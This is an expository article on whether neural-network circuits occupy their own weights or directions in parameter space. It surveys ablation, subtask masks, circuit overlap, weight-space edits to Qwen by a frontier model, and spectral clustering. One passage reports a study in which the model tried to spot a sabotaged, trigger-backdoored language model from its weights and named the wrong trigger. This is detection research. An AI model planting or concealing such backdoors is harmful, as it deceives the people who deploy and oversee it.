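# Modularity of neural network circuits and whether they are localised in parameter space

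## What it means for a circuit to be located in the weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of their work is finding circuits, small parts of a network that together do one identifiable job, such as continuing a repeated phrase or making a verb agree with its subject. They find circuits mostly by interfering with a network while it runs and seeing which behaviour breaks. These experiments show that a part matters, but they show much less about where the circuit sits among the network's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the network does. A circuit could have some weights to itself, which researchers could then isolate, study and delete, or it could share all of its weights with many other circuits.

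Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that the field has concentrated on networks' activations and has paid little attention to how the weights produce them. As a result, it is easy to confuse three claims, even though each can be true while the next is false: that a behaviour has a circuit, that the circuit occupies its own parameters, and that a given method can find those parameters.

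### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinearity, a simple fixed function that usually acts on each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero. For two matrices W₁ and W₂, with σ for the nonlinearity between them, the network computes

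y = W₂ σ(W₁ x).

The numbers in the middle, σ(W₁ x), are activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each position in the middle list is a hidden unit, or neuron. Without the nonlinearity σ, the two matrices could be replaced by their product, and depth would add nothing to what the network can compute.

A network's weights, written out one after another, form a single long vector. Parameter space is the space of all such vectors, with one axis per weight, so a model with a billion weights is one point in a space of a billion dimensions. Training moves the point to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions fall from the right answers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that parameter space is the natural place to look for a network's mechanisms, since training writes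 them into the weight vector. The difficulty is that a single vector has no obvious division into parts, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

### Circuits and ablation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP layers, which consist of neurons, work on each position separately. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are components, the units that the architecture supplies. Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP layer.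 *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) counts each MLP layer as a single component, which gives 144 components in total.

A circuit is a set of components or weights, with their connections, that together carry out an identified computation. The exact definition varies between papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines circuits as sub-graphs made of features, the basic units of what a network represents, and the weights that connect them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) selects the important components and automatically includes their connections. Under this second definition, a circuit includes all the weights of a selected attention head, whether or not the computation uses them.

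The best-known example is a pair of attention heads. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reads "Ada" again. A head in an early layer has already written, at each position, which token came just before it, so the position of "Lovelace" is marked "preceded by Ada". A head in a later layer, working at the second "Ada", attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Elhage and colleagues named the later head an induction head, and found that such heads in a small two-layer model could continue even repeated sequences of random tokens. The later head needs the earlier one because, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains, a head scores a pair of positions using only what those two positions hold, so information about the preceding token must already be there.

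The standard test is ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models synthetic sequences to predict and set the output of every induction head to zero. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and was much weaker but still above chance in a model with 3 billion. Removing anything from a network tends to hurt performance, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little damage, which is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the induction heads. Ablation can also miss components that matter because, as Ji and colleagues note, removing any one of several components that share a role may have no visible effect.

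### Three meanings of "localised"

When researchers call a behaviour localised, they may mean that it depends on a few architectural components, a few individual weights, or a few directions in parameter space.

The weakest claim is that a circuit is located in particular components, such as attention heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that early in the training of Pythia-1B, the circuits for subject-verb agreement ran almost entirely through two of the model's 128 heads, both in the last layer. Later in training, a head two layers below took over much of their importance. Each head still contains millions of weights, each an axis of parameter space, and those weights may serve more than one function. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found several overlapping sub-functions within heads that earlier work had labelled "name movers"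 because they copy the right name to the end of a sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues also found computations that spread over several heads in the attention layers of a small language model. Li and Subramani found that ablating the component-level circuit for one task hurt a different task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit did. A behaviour can therefore depend on a few components even if none of their parameters serve that behaviour alone.

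The strictest claim is that a circuit is localised in individual weights, meaning that a short list of entries in the weight matrices carries out the computation and that setting those entries to zero would remove it. Some methods for making a model forget things are based on this claim. WAGLE, one of the methods that *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares, scores weights by their influence on what the model should forget, and is designed to preserve the model's other abilities.

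A direction in parameter space specifies a change to many weights at once in fixed proportions. It takes up one dimension, as a single weight does, but a list of weights would not identify it. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They think a single vector in parameter space implements this knowledge, even though neurons scattered over several layers may take part in storing it. Removing the part of the weights that lies along this vector should not change the output on inputs that don't require the fact. The editing method ROME assumes something similar within one matrix. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), ROME replaces a fact by adding a matrix of the form uvᵀ, the product of a column and a row, to a single weight matrix. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, such an edit can change all million weights, although 2,000 numbers are enough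 to specify it.

Localisation also differs from modularity. A module is a part of a network whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network. A circuit may occupy a small set of weights without being a module, if changing those weights alters what many other weights do.

### How a rotation hides two circuits

A small linear network can illustrate the difference between weights and directions. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and it copies each input to the matching output. The obvious solution makes both weight matrices the identity, so four of the eight weights are zero. Drawn as lines, the nonzero weights would form two separate circuits, one running from input 1 through hidden unit 1 to output 1, and the other from input 2 through hidden unit 2 to output 2. Zeroing hidden unit 1 would set output 1 to zero and leave output 2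 unchanged.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undo the rotation afterwards. The first matrix gets the rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and the second gets the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The hidden units then hold

h₁ = 0.71 (x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = 0.71 (x₁ + x₂),

and the outputs come to

y₁ = 0.71 (h₁ + h₂) = x₁ and y₂ = 0.71 (h₂ − h₁) = x₂.

The network computes the same function as before, but all eight weights now have a magnitude of about 0.71. Every first-layer weight feeds both outputs, and every second-layer weight carries a blend of both inputs, so the wiring diagram shows one dense block. Zeroing hidden unit 1 turns both outputs into the average of the two inputs.

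A careful analyst could still rescue the two circuits here. The four weights that touch input 1 or output 1 will copy input 1 correctly with the other four set to zero, because the inputs and outputs have kept their own axes. Deep inside a larger network this help may be missing, since rotations may have mixed the layers on both sides. Take a matrix that passes one signal on at strength 3 and another at strength 1, and rotate the layers before and after it by 45 degrees. It becomes the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is a sum of two pieces:

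- the strong signal's piece, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5);
- the weak signal's piece, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

Both signals use all four weights, so deleting individual weights cannot remove one signal and leave the other intact. Subtracting one piece of the weight matrix can, so these two computations are localised in directions rather than in individual weights.

Linear algebra offers a way to find such pieces. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The matrix above sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the strengths of the two signals. Singular vectors extend this to any matrix. They pair each of a set of perpendicular input directions with the output direction the matrix sends it to, and the singular value is the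 amount of stretch. Every matrix is therefore a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one input direction and writes one output direction. Ahmad and colleagues used this decomposition to look inside attention heads. In the example above, it recovers the two signals because they lie along perpendicular directions and differ in strength, but the signals in a trained network may not meet these conditions.

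How much of this carries over to real networks depends on their nonlinearities. In a linear network, replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix g (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). A ReLU between the matrices removes most of this freedom. One can still reorder the neurons, or scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, but an arbitrary rotation would change the function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that nonlinear networks can also realise one function with many settings of the weights, each with its own hidden activations.

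Attention heads allow many more linear changes to their weights that leave the model's behaviour unchanged than MLP neurons do. In a standard head, the query and key matrices, which decide where the head looks, matter only through their product, so Zhao and colleagues can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them. The same holds for the value and output matrices, which decide what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about the residual stream: one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave as before. The individual axes of the residual stream are therefore arbitrary, unlike individual neurons. There is also some evidence that neurons are useful units for describing a model's computations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that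 MLP neurons describe these computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations in more interpretable units. Rotation is thus a more serious problem for locating circuits in attention heads and the residual stream than in MLP neurons.

### What the claim assumes, and who relies on it

Practical interest in whether circuits are localised comes largely from people who want to take networks apart or change them. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as carving a network "at its joints", so that one can study the parts in isolation. Bushnaq and colleagues go further and say that a network without modularity could not be decomposed into separate working units at all. Editing also requires separable parts, because someone who rewrites a stored fact wants to leave neighbouring facts unchanged. Removing a capability, such as knowledge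 that a developer does not want a public model to have, requires them too. If the capability shares its weights with harmless skills, deleting it damages them, and if other weights can do the same job, the deletion may fail. Li and Subramani list model editing and safety interventions among the applications that assume circuits are modular.

What these applications take for granted comes to four assumptions.

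1. Different behaviours use different computations.
2. Each computation has its own weights, or its own directions in parameter space.
3. These groups of weights or directions are weakly coupled, so that changing one group hardly alters the effect of changing another.
4. The matrix or graph that the analyst has chosen shows the grouping in the basis (the set of axes) in which the analyst examines it.

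Assumption 1 is about what the network does, and it can fail if the network solves many tasks with one general procedure. Assumption 2 can fail even when the computations differ, because of superposition. In superposition, a network has more features or circuits than dimensions to keep them apart, so it uses overlapping directions or weights for them.

Assumption 3 is a matter of degree and can be measured. Ji and colleagues treat the parameters of each component as a block of coordinates, shift two blocks together, and compare the change in the model's predictions with the sum of the changes that each shift causes alone. The difference consists of mixed terms, which contain both shifts. When these terms are small, the two blocks affect the loss nearly independently. For small shifts, the leading mixed term comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature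 of the loss.

The rotated copying network breaks assumption 4. Each of the two copying computations still has four weights that can perform it on their own, but a graph of the hidden units and their connections shows a single block. An analyst who concluded from that graph that the network has no separate computations would be wrong.

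## Whether a behaviour has a circuit of its own

The rotated copying network was built to contain two computations, but in a trained network nobody knows beforehand whether two behaviours use separate computations or share one. Researchers therefore have to test assumption 1 and the functional part of assumption 2, which concerns whether some weights serve only one behaviour. They usually do this by finding a circuit for each of several tasks and comparing the circuits.

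### A mask for each subtask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ran this comparison on individual weights. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask for one subtask at a time. A mask gives every weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove), so the masked network uses the weights

w′ᵢ = bᵢ wᵢ, with bᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so each weight gets a number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping it. This probability starts at 0.9. Training draws random masks from these probabilities, measures the loss on the subtask and adjusts the lᵢ, while a penalty favours removing weights that are unnecessary for the subtask. After training, the final mask keeps the weights with a probability above one half. Csordás and colleagues used binary masks because a mask with values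 in between could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

They looked for two properties. Specialisation means that the network uses different weights for very different functions. Reuse means that it uses the same weights whenever it repeats a function. An engineer building a calculator would want both, with one adder for every sum and one multiplier for every product.

To test for specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units, with an extra input specifying which to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. A feedforward network that kept only its addition weights tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.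 In the same test, an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input in steps, tended to give invalid answers. They took this to suggest that the two operations were more intertwined in the LSTM than in the feedforward network.

Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse by training networks to compute a + b and c + d from four numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One adder could have served for both, since the feedforward network received one pair at a time and the LSTM could process the pairs in sequence, but training produced two. Removing all the weights kept by the mask for a + b reduced the LSTM's accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2%, while its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. In the feedforward network, accuracy after removal was 20% on a + b and 94% on c + d. How much two computations shared weights depended more on whether they had inputs and outputs in common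 than on whether they were the same computation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks have difficulty learning to send data to a shared module because the same weights have to move the data and transform it.

They also found specialisation in image classifiers, where they had expected the classes to share most of their features. Some weights mattered for only one class, and removing them significantly lowered accuracy on that class. The network's mistakes after the removal showed which classes relied on similar features. On a language task with short commands, they found weights that the network needed only for certain combinations of commands, although the same rules covered all combinations.

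These results support assumption 1 in small networks. In the double addition, even identical computations had separate weights, which is more than the assumption requires. But a mask can only detect circuits that are localised in individual weights, so it could not separate the two signals in the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Training a mask also only searches for some set of weights that can do the subtask, and the full network may do it in another way. The inverted mask gives stronger evidence, because it shows that the remaining weights cannot do the subtask on their own. Csordás and colleagues point out that this check works only if the two sets of weights are disjoint.

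### Ten operations on strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) chose tasks that have more in common than addition and multiplication do. The tasks were ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, repeating it, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They trained one transformer with about 58 million weights on all ten, and then trained a mask for each operation. The masks act on the activations of individual neurons in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Wherever a mask has a 0, the activation is replaced by its average over examples of that operation.

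They tested the method on transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from short programs, so the correct circuits were known. The method recovered every neuron in those circuits.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's predictions match the full model's. It is 1 when the predictions are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Each circuit for an operation on a single string scored at least 0.94 on its own operation. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90% accuracy, and the circuit for swapping could do so with 65% accuracy. The copying circuit, however, got almost no repetitions right, even though copying a string twice repeats it. The reversing circuit had an accuracy of 0% on copying, and the copying circuit had an accuracy of 10% on reversing.

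Operations on two strings had a similar pattern. The circuit for "prepend", which puts the second string before the first, deleted the second string with 88% accuracy but prepended with 73% accuracy. The circuit for deleting the second string could not prepend at all.

Mondorf and colleagues report that functionally similar circuits share many neurons. They also merged circuits into subnetworks that could explain the model's behaviour on tasks the original circuits did not cover. Related operations in this model seem to have circuits that partly overlap. Some circuits do most of what another circuit does and more, as we would expect if the model reuses parts of a computation. The overlap fits the pattern that Csordás and colleagues found, since all ten operations share their inputs and outputs.

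Two details of the measurement affect how far these figures can be trusted. Different operations often produce the same symbol at the same position, which makes circuits look more alike than they are. For example, the copying circuit's faithfulness on repetition was 0.45 over all positions, but only 0.17 at the positions where the two correct outputs differ. The measurement may also make circuits look less alike than they are. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the copying circuit on repetition, they kept the average activations from the copying examples. Those examples all contain the instruction to copy, so the averages may carry that instruction. This, rather than missing components in the circuit, could explain some of the failures on other tasks.

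### Consistency and specificity in language models

Most circuit research studies language models that were not trained on a neat list of operations. A circuit in such a model usually has to be necessary (removing it damages the behaviour) and sufficient (it can reproduce the behaviour alone). Li and Subramani also require a circuit to be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units take part from one example of the task to the next, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks. A circuit that isn't specific can pass the necessity test merely because the model needs those units for everything.

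They examined five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, among them addition, Boolean logic, and choosing the right name to end a sentence. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored how much every unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. The circuit for the task consists of the units that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits. Consistency is then the average share of a per-example circuit that the task circuit covers. For specificity, let D(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablation of the circuit for task B. The specificity gap is

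D(A, A) − the average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B,

and it is near zero if a task suffers as much from losing other tasks' circuits as from losing its own.

Li and Subramani did all this twice, once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the units and once with single MLP neurons. They scored the units with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a unit's activation between a normal and an altered prompt by the gradient of the output, averaged over steps between the two prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with another signal that it passes backwards through the network.

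| Units and scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are stable across examples of a task but differ little between tasks. Neuron circuits differ clearly between tasks, but a typical example uses mostly neurons outside the task's circuit. Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in one model, and found them about as specific to a task as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

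Part of the overlap between component circuits follows from how few components there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. A per-example circuit contains the top 23 components, and under EAP-IG, MLP blocks make up more than nine-tenths of the components in the Gemma models' circuits. Two circuits that each contain 21 of the 26 blocks must share at least 16, whatever the tasks are. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which is not specific to any task.

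Tasks may overlap like this because they share an algorithm, or because they each depend on general-purpose parts, such as MLP blocks that put words into a usable form. The two explanations have different consequences for assumption 1. Earlier researchers often preferred the first. Li and Subramani cite researchers who found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium had 78% of their attention heads in common and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani favour the second explanation, at least for many of the shared parts, because component circuits overlap even for addition and science questions.

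They also split pairs of component circuits into shared and unshared parts, and ablated each part alone. If the shared parts were only infrastructure, one might expect the unshared parts to carry what is specific to a task. This held for addition, where ablating the unshared parts removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared parts hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. So at the level of components, only addition seems to have a circuit of its own.

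The neuron results fit assumption 1 better. The neurons that recur across examples make up a small share of any one example's circuit, but ablating them usually does a lot of damage, mostly to the task they were found on. The one clear exception is the name-choosing task, whose accuracy did not change when its neuron circuit was ablated. Consistency may be low because different sums use different neurons or because the scores are noisy, and the experiment does not show which. Either way, someone who wanted to delete a skill would have trouble listing the neurons to remove, because a list made from one set of examples would miss most of the neurons that matter in another example.

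### Several circuits for one behaviour

The two scoring methods also locate a task's circuit in different places. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For the same task in the same model, EAP-IG and RelP produced component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. One of the methods may be less accurate, or a behaviour may have several circuits that satisfy the criteria equally well.

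In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They defined a circuit as any part of the network with a path from input to output, and its error as the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. They found 85 circuits with zero error.

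Méloux and colleagues then started with an algorithm and looked for neurons in the network that might implement it. XOR can be computed from simpler logical operations in more than one way. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and accepts either case. They tested both algorithms with interventions, changing the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm, making the matching change to the neurons, and comparing the outputs. An algorithm passed if the outputs agreed every time. Both passed, and 159 different assignments of intermediate steps to neurons fitted perfectly. The interventions therefore did not settle which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

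In a still smaller example, two hidden units both hold the input x, the output is their sum, and the network answers "yes" if the sum is positive. Unit 1 alone, unit 2 alone and the two together all give the right answer every time, so there are three circuits with no error. Two reasonable rules for choosing among them put the circuit in different places. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the pair but leaves a tie between the single units. Looking for the units the network cannot do without selects the pair, because the behaviour breaks only when both units are removed.

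Some of the 85 XOR circuits may differ only by harmless connections, and a preference for small circuits would discard those variants. Nobody can enumerate the circuits in language models, so it is hard to say how far this problem extends to them. But language models have many more parts, and often several can do the same job, as the failure of single ablations in redundant networks shows. There is therefore little reason to expect a behaviour in a language model to have a unique circuit.

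Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A pragmatic one is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Another is to tighten the criteria so that fewer explanations pass. They also mention a proposal that an explanation should satisfy several complementary criteria at once. Philosophers of science have long accepted that one phenomenon can have many explanations, when these answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this defence by design, because they compared explanations of the same behaviour that follow the same rules.

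The pragmatic reply may be enough for predicting what a network will do next, but it is less helpful for locating a circuit. If several sets of neurons or weights fit a behaviour equally well, the location of its circuit is undefined until someone adds a further criterion, and it depends on which criterion they add. The criterion could be size, necessity, or, as in some weight decompositions, that the network keeps working when any combination of unneeded parts is removed. A claim that a circuit occupies certain parameters is therefore incomplete without the criterion used to select them.

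### What a successful edit shows about location

Manipulation does not clearly supply such a criterion, because changing a few weights may change a behaviour and little else even if the behaviour was not located in those weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, found that where interventions on activations locate a fact does not predict where an edit to the fact will work. Li and Subramani see their own results as consistent with this. An edit can succeed far from where a fact is stored if it changes the information on the way to the output.

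In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that is known to often get stuck repeating itself while reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra could examine and change the weights with Python code, but could not use gradients. It changed 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

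The edit does what Takehi and colleagues reported. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reran the edited model under the same limit of 32,768 tokens, and it finished and solved 52.1% of the problems. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reproduced other parts of the work, in which Astra wrote and interpreted small networks. They did not repeat the Qwen edit, but cite an outside analysis which found that the gain comes from stopping the loops rather than from better mathematics. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes a control that is consistent with this finding. Astra's best edit to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

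It would be natural to say that Astra found the loop circuit. Syed worked out what the edit does. It affects the output matrices of the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19, in the columns that belong to 64 neurons of each block. In each layer it has the form

W′ = W − 6 u uᵀ W,

where u is a direction in the residual stream with length 1. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀW′ = −5 uᵀW. Whatever the 64 neurons used to write along u, they now write with the opposite sign and five times the strength. Like a ROME edit, the change in each layer has rank one, so it is localised in a direction and not in individual weights.

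Other edits to the same model raise its score by changing quite different parts of it. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra search for an edit three more times, independently. All three searches ended in layer 23, the last layer. Syed instead used ordinary gradient training but let only a small number of weights change, either those with the largest gradients or those at random positions.

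| Edit | Location | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 40.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, main search | layer 23 | 1,023 | 29.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, first repeat | layer 23 | 1,037,572 | 5.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, second repeat | layer 23 | 1,981,083 | 27.3 |
| Syed, largest gradients | mostly layers 0 to 2 | 140 | 23.6 |
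| Syed, random positions | whole network | 1,398 | 0.9 |
| Syed, random positions | whole network | 139,750 | 28.0 |

Syed's figures come from a limit of 4,096 tokens, at which Astra's original edit gains only about four points, so they are not directly comparable with the others. But the conclusion about location does not depend on which edit is best. A successful edit does not show where the fault is, because edits succeeded in the first three layers, in layers 15 and 19, in the last layer, and in a random sample of weights from the whole network. The last row is the strongest evidence, since an edit of about the same size as Astra's, at random positions, also stopped the loops once training had set its values. At 1,398 weights the choice of positions did matter, since random ones failed while gradient-chosen ones gained 27.5 points.

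Some simple mathematics explains why small edits are so easy to find. Let B(w) measure a behaviour of a network with weights w, for example how likely it is to finish an answer. For a small change δ to the weights,

B(w + δ) ≈ B(w) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which B changes with each weight. Anyone who wants to raise B by an amount c can use any δ for which g · δ = c. In a network with N weights, these solutions fill a flat surface of N − 1 dimensions. Even a single weight will do, if its gradient gᵢ is not zero and the required change c/gᵢ is small enough for the approximation to hold. Weights that feed a circuit, or that act on its output, have nonzero gradients just as the circuit's own weights do. A small edit that works therefore shows that the behaviour is sensitive to those weights, which is a much weaker claim than that they carry it out.

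Syed's smallest edit changes 140 weights, 113 of which lie in four columns in layers 0 to 2. Each of these columns multiplies an activation that hardly varies. If the activation is always near μ, changing its column by a vector Δ adds roughly μΔ to the residual stream at every position, whatever the text. Qwen's linear layers have no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to a layer's output, so training used these columns as a substitute. Syed then added three fixed vectors to the original model's activations without changing any weights. On 96 problems this gave an accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for a model edited only in the four columns and 11.5% for the original, though the vectors ended somewhat fewer loops than the column edit did. The four columns are a convenient place to change the model's behaviour, but nothing suggests that they produced the loops.

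Measurements provide better evidence than the success of the edit that Astra's direction u is related to looping. The 64 neurons write 40% to 56% more along u when the model loops than when it finishes. But u cannot fully explain looping, because Syed's edit, which has little in common with Astra's, also stops the loops and does so without suppressing this signal. In texts where the original model looped, the residual stream's alignment with u in layer 15 was 0.214 before editing, 0.206 after Syed's edit and 0.065 after Astra's.

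The effects of such edits also don't add up as the effects of separate parts would. Syed divided his edit of 1,398 weights into the 888 inside the four columns and the 510 outside. Each part alone let the model finish its reasoning on about 60 to 65 of 500 problems, while both together let it finish on about 342. He suspects that the push has little effect below some threshold. Testing one group of weights at a time would have missed most of the edit's effect, and assumption 3 rules out this kind of coupling.

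An editor's own account of what it found does not settle whether a behaviour has a circuit of its own. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search without understanding. Goworek and colleagues found a related problem when they asked Astra to pick out a sabotaged language model from its weights alone. When the sabotage had been present throughout training, Astra chose the right model in all ten runs but named the wrong trigger each time, probably because it mistook traces of the gibberish the model was trained to produce for the phrase that triggers it.

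An edit can even install a behaviour where there was none. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models edit weaker ones so that the weaker models would perform a task without examples in the prompt. In most runs the editors measured how such examples shift the residual stream, and wrote that shift into the weights. The sparsest of these edits used MLP units that had been nearly silent, and made them respond to the format of the prompt. Those units then carry the behaviour, but only because the editor put it there. The original model used other weights to produce the same shift from examples in the prompt.

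## Clusters in the network's wiring

Researchers using masks or edits start with a behaviour and look for weights connected with it. They can instead start with the weights, treating the network as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and checking whether it divides into modules. This requires no data, list of tasks or knowledge of what the network computes. If the modules matched circuits, researchers could locate the circuits from the wiring alone.

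### Cutting a graph at its weak links

The edge between two neurons has the absolute value of the weight that connects them, so a strong negative weight counts as much as a strong positive one. Neurons in the same layer have no edge between them. The degree of a neuron is the sum of its edges, and the volume of a group A, written vol(A), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Let W(A, Ā) be the total weight of the edges between A and everything outside it. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into groups A₁ to Aₖ is

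n-cut = W(A₁, Ā₁)/vol(A₁) + … + W(Aₖ, Āₖ)/vol(Aₖ).

The n-cut is the sum, over all groups, of the share of each group's edge weight that leads out of the group, so a low n-cut means the groups are nearly separate.

For example, four neurons in a row might have a weight of 4 between a and b, 1 between b and c, and 4 between c and d. Their degrees are 4, 5, 5 and 4. Splitting {a, b} from {c, d} cuts only the edge of weight 1, and each group has a volume of 9, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22. Splitting {a, c} from {b, d} cuts all three edges, which have a total weight of 9, so the n-cut is 9/9 + 9/9 = 2, the worst possible value for two groups.

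Dividing by the volume prevents trivial answers, such as splitting off a single weakly connected neuron. Suppose a fifth neuron, e, has a single edge of weight 0.5 to a. The cut with the least total weight would separate e from the rest. But all of e's weight crosses that cut, so the n-cut is 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/18.5 = 1.03, while splitting {e, a, b} from {c, d} gives 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.21.

The n-cut can also be interpreted in terms of a random walk, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. A walker moves from neuron to neuron, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. For two groups, the n-cut is the probability that a walker in the first group leaves it at the next step, plus the probability that a walker in the second group leaves that one. In the good split above, each probability is one in nine.

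### From eigenvectors to groups

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem and rounds off the answer. The usual version has five steps:

1. Put the edge weights into a matrix W and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − W.
3. Find the k vectors u with the smallest values of λ that satisfy Lu = λDu.
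4. Give each neuron k coordinates, namely its entries in these k vectors.
5. Group the neurons by their coordinates with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.

For the four neurons in a row, L has the rows (4, −4, 0, 0), (−4, 5, −1, 0), (0, −1, 5, −4) and (0, 0, −4, 4). It is useful because of what happens when each neuron gets a number f:

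fᵀLf = 4(f_a − f_b)² + (f_b − f_c)² + 4(f_c − f_d)².

Each edge adds to the total its weight times the squared difference between its two neurons' numbers. The total is small only if strongly linked neurons have similar numbers. Giving every neuron the same number makes the total zero, but this solution, with λ = 0, does not divide the neurons into groups. The next solution has λ = 0.2 and u = (1, 0.8, −0.8, −1). The signs of u put a and b in one group and c and d in the other.

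If f takes only two values, one for each group, and its degree-weighted sum is zero, then fᵀLf divided by fᵀDf equals the n-cut. For the good split, f is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the ratio is 4/18 = 0.22. The eigenvector minimises the same ratio without the restriction to two values, so its ratio of 0.2 is a lower bound on the n-cut of any split into two groups.

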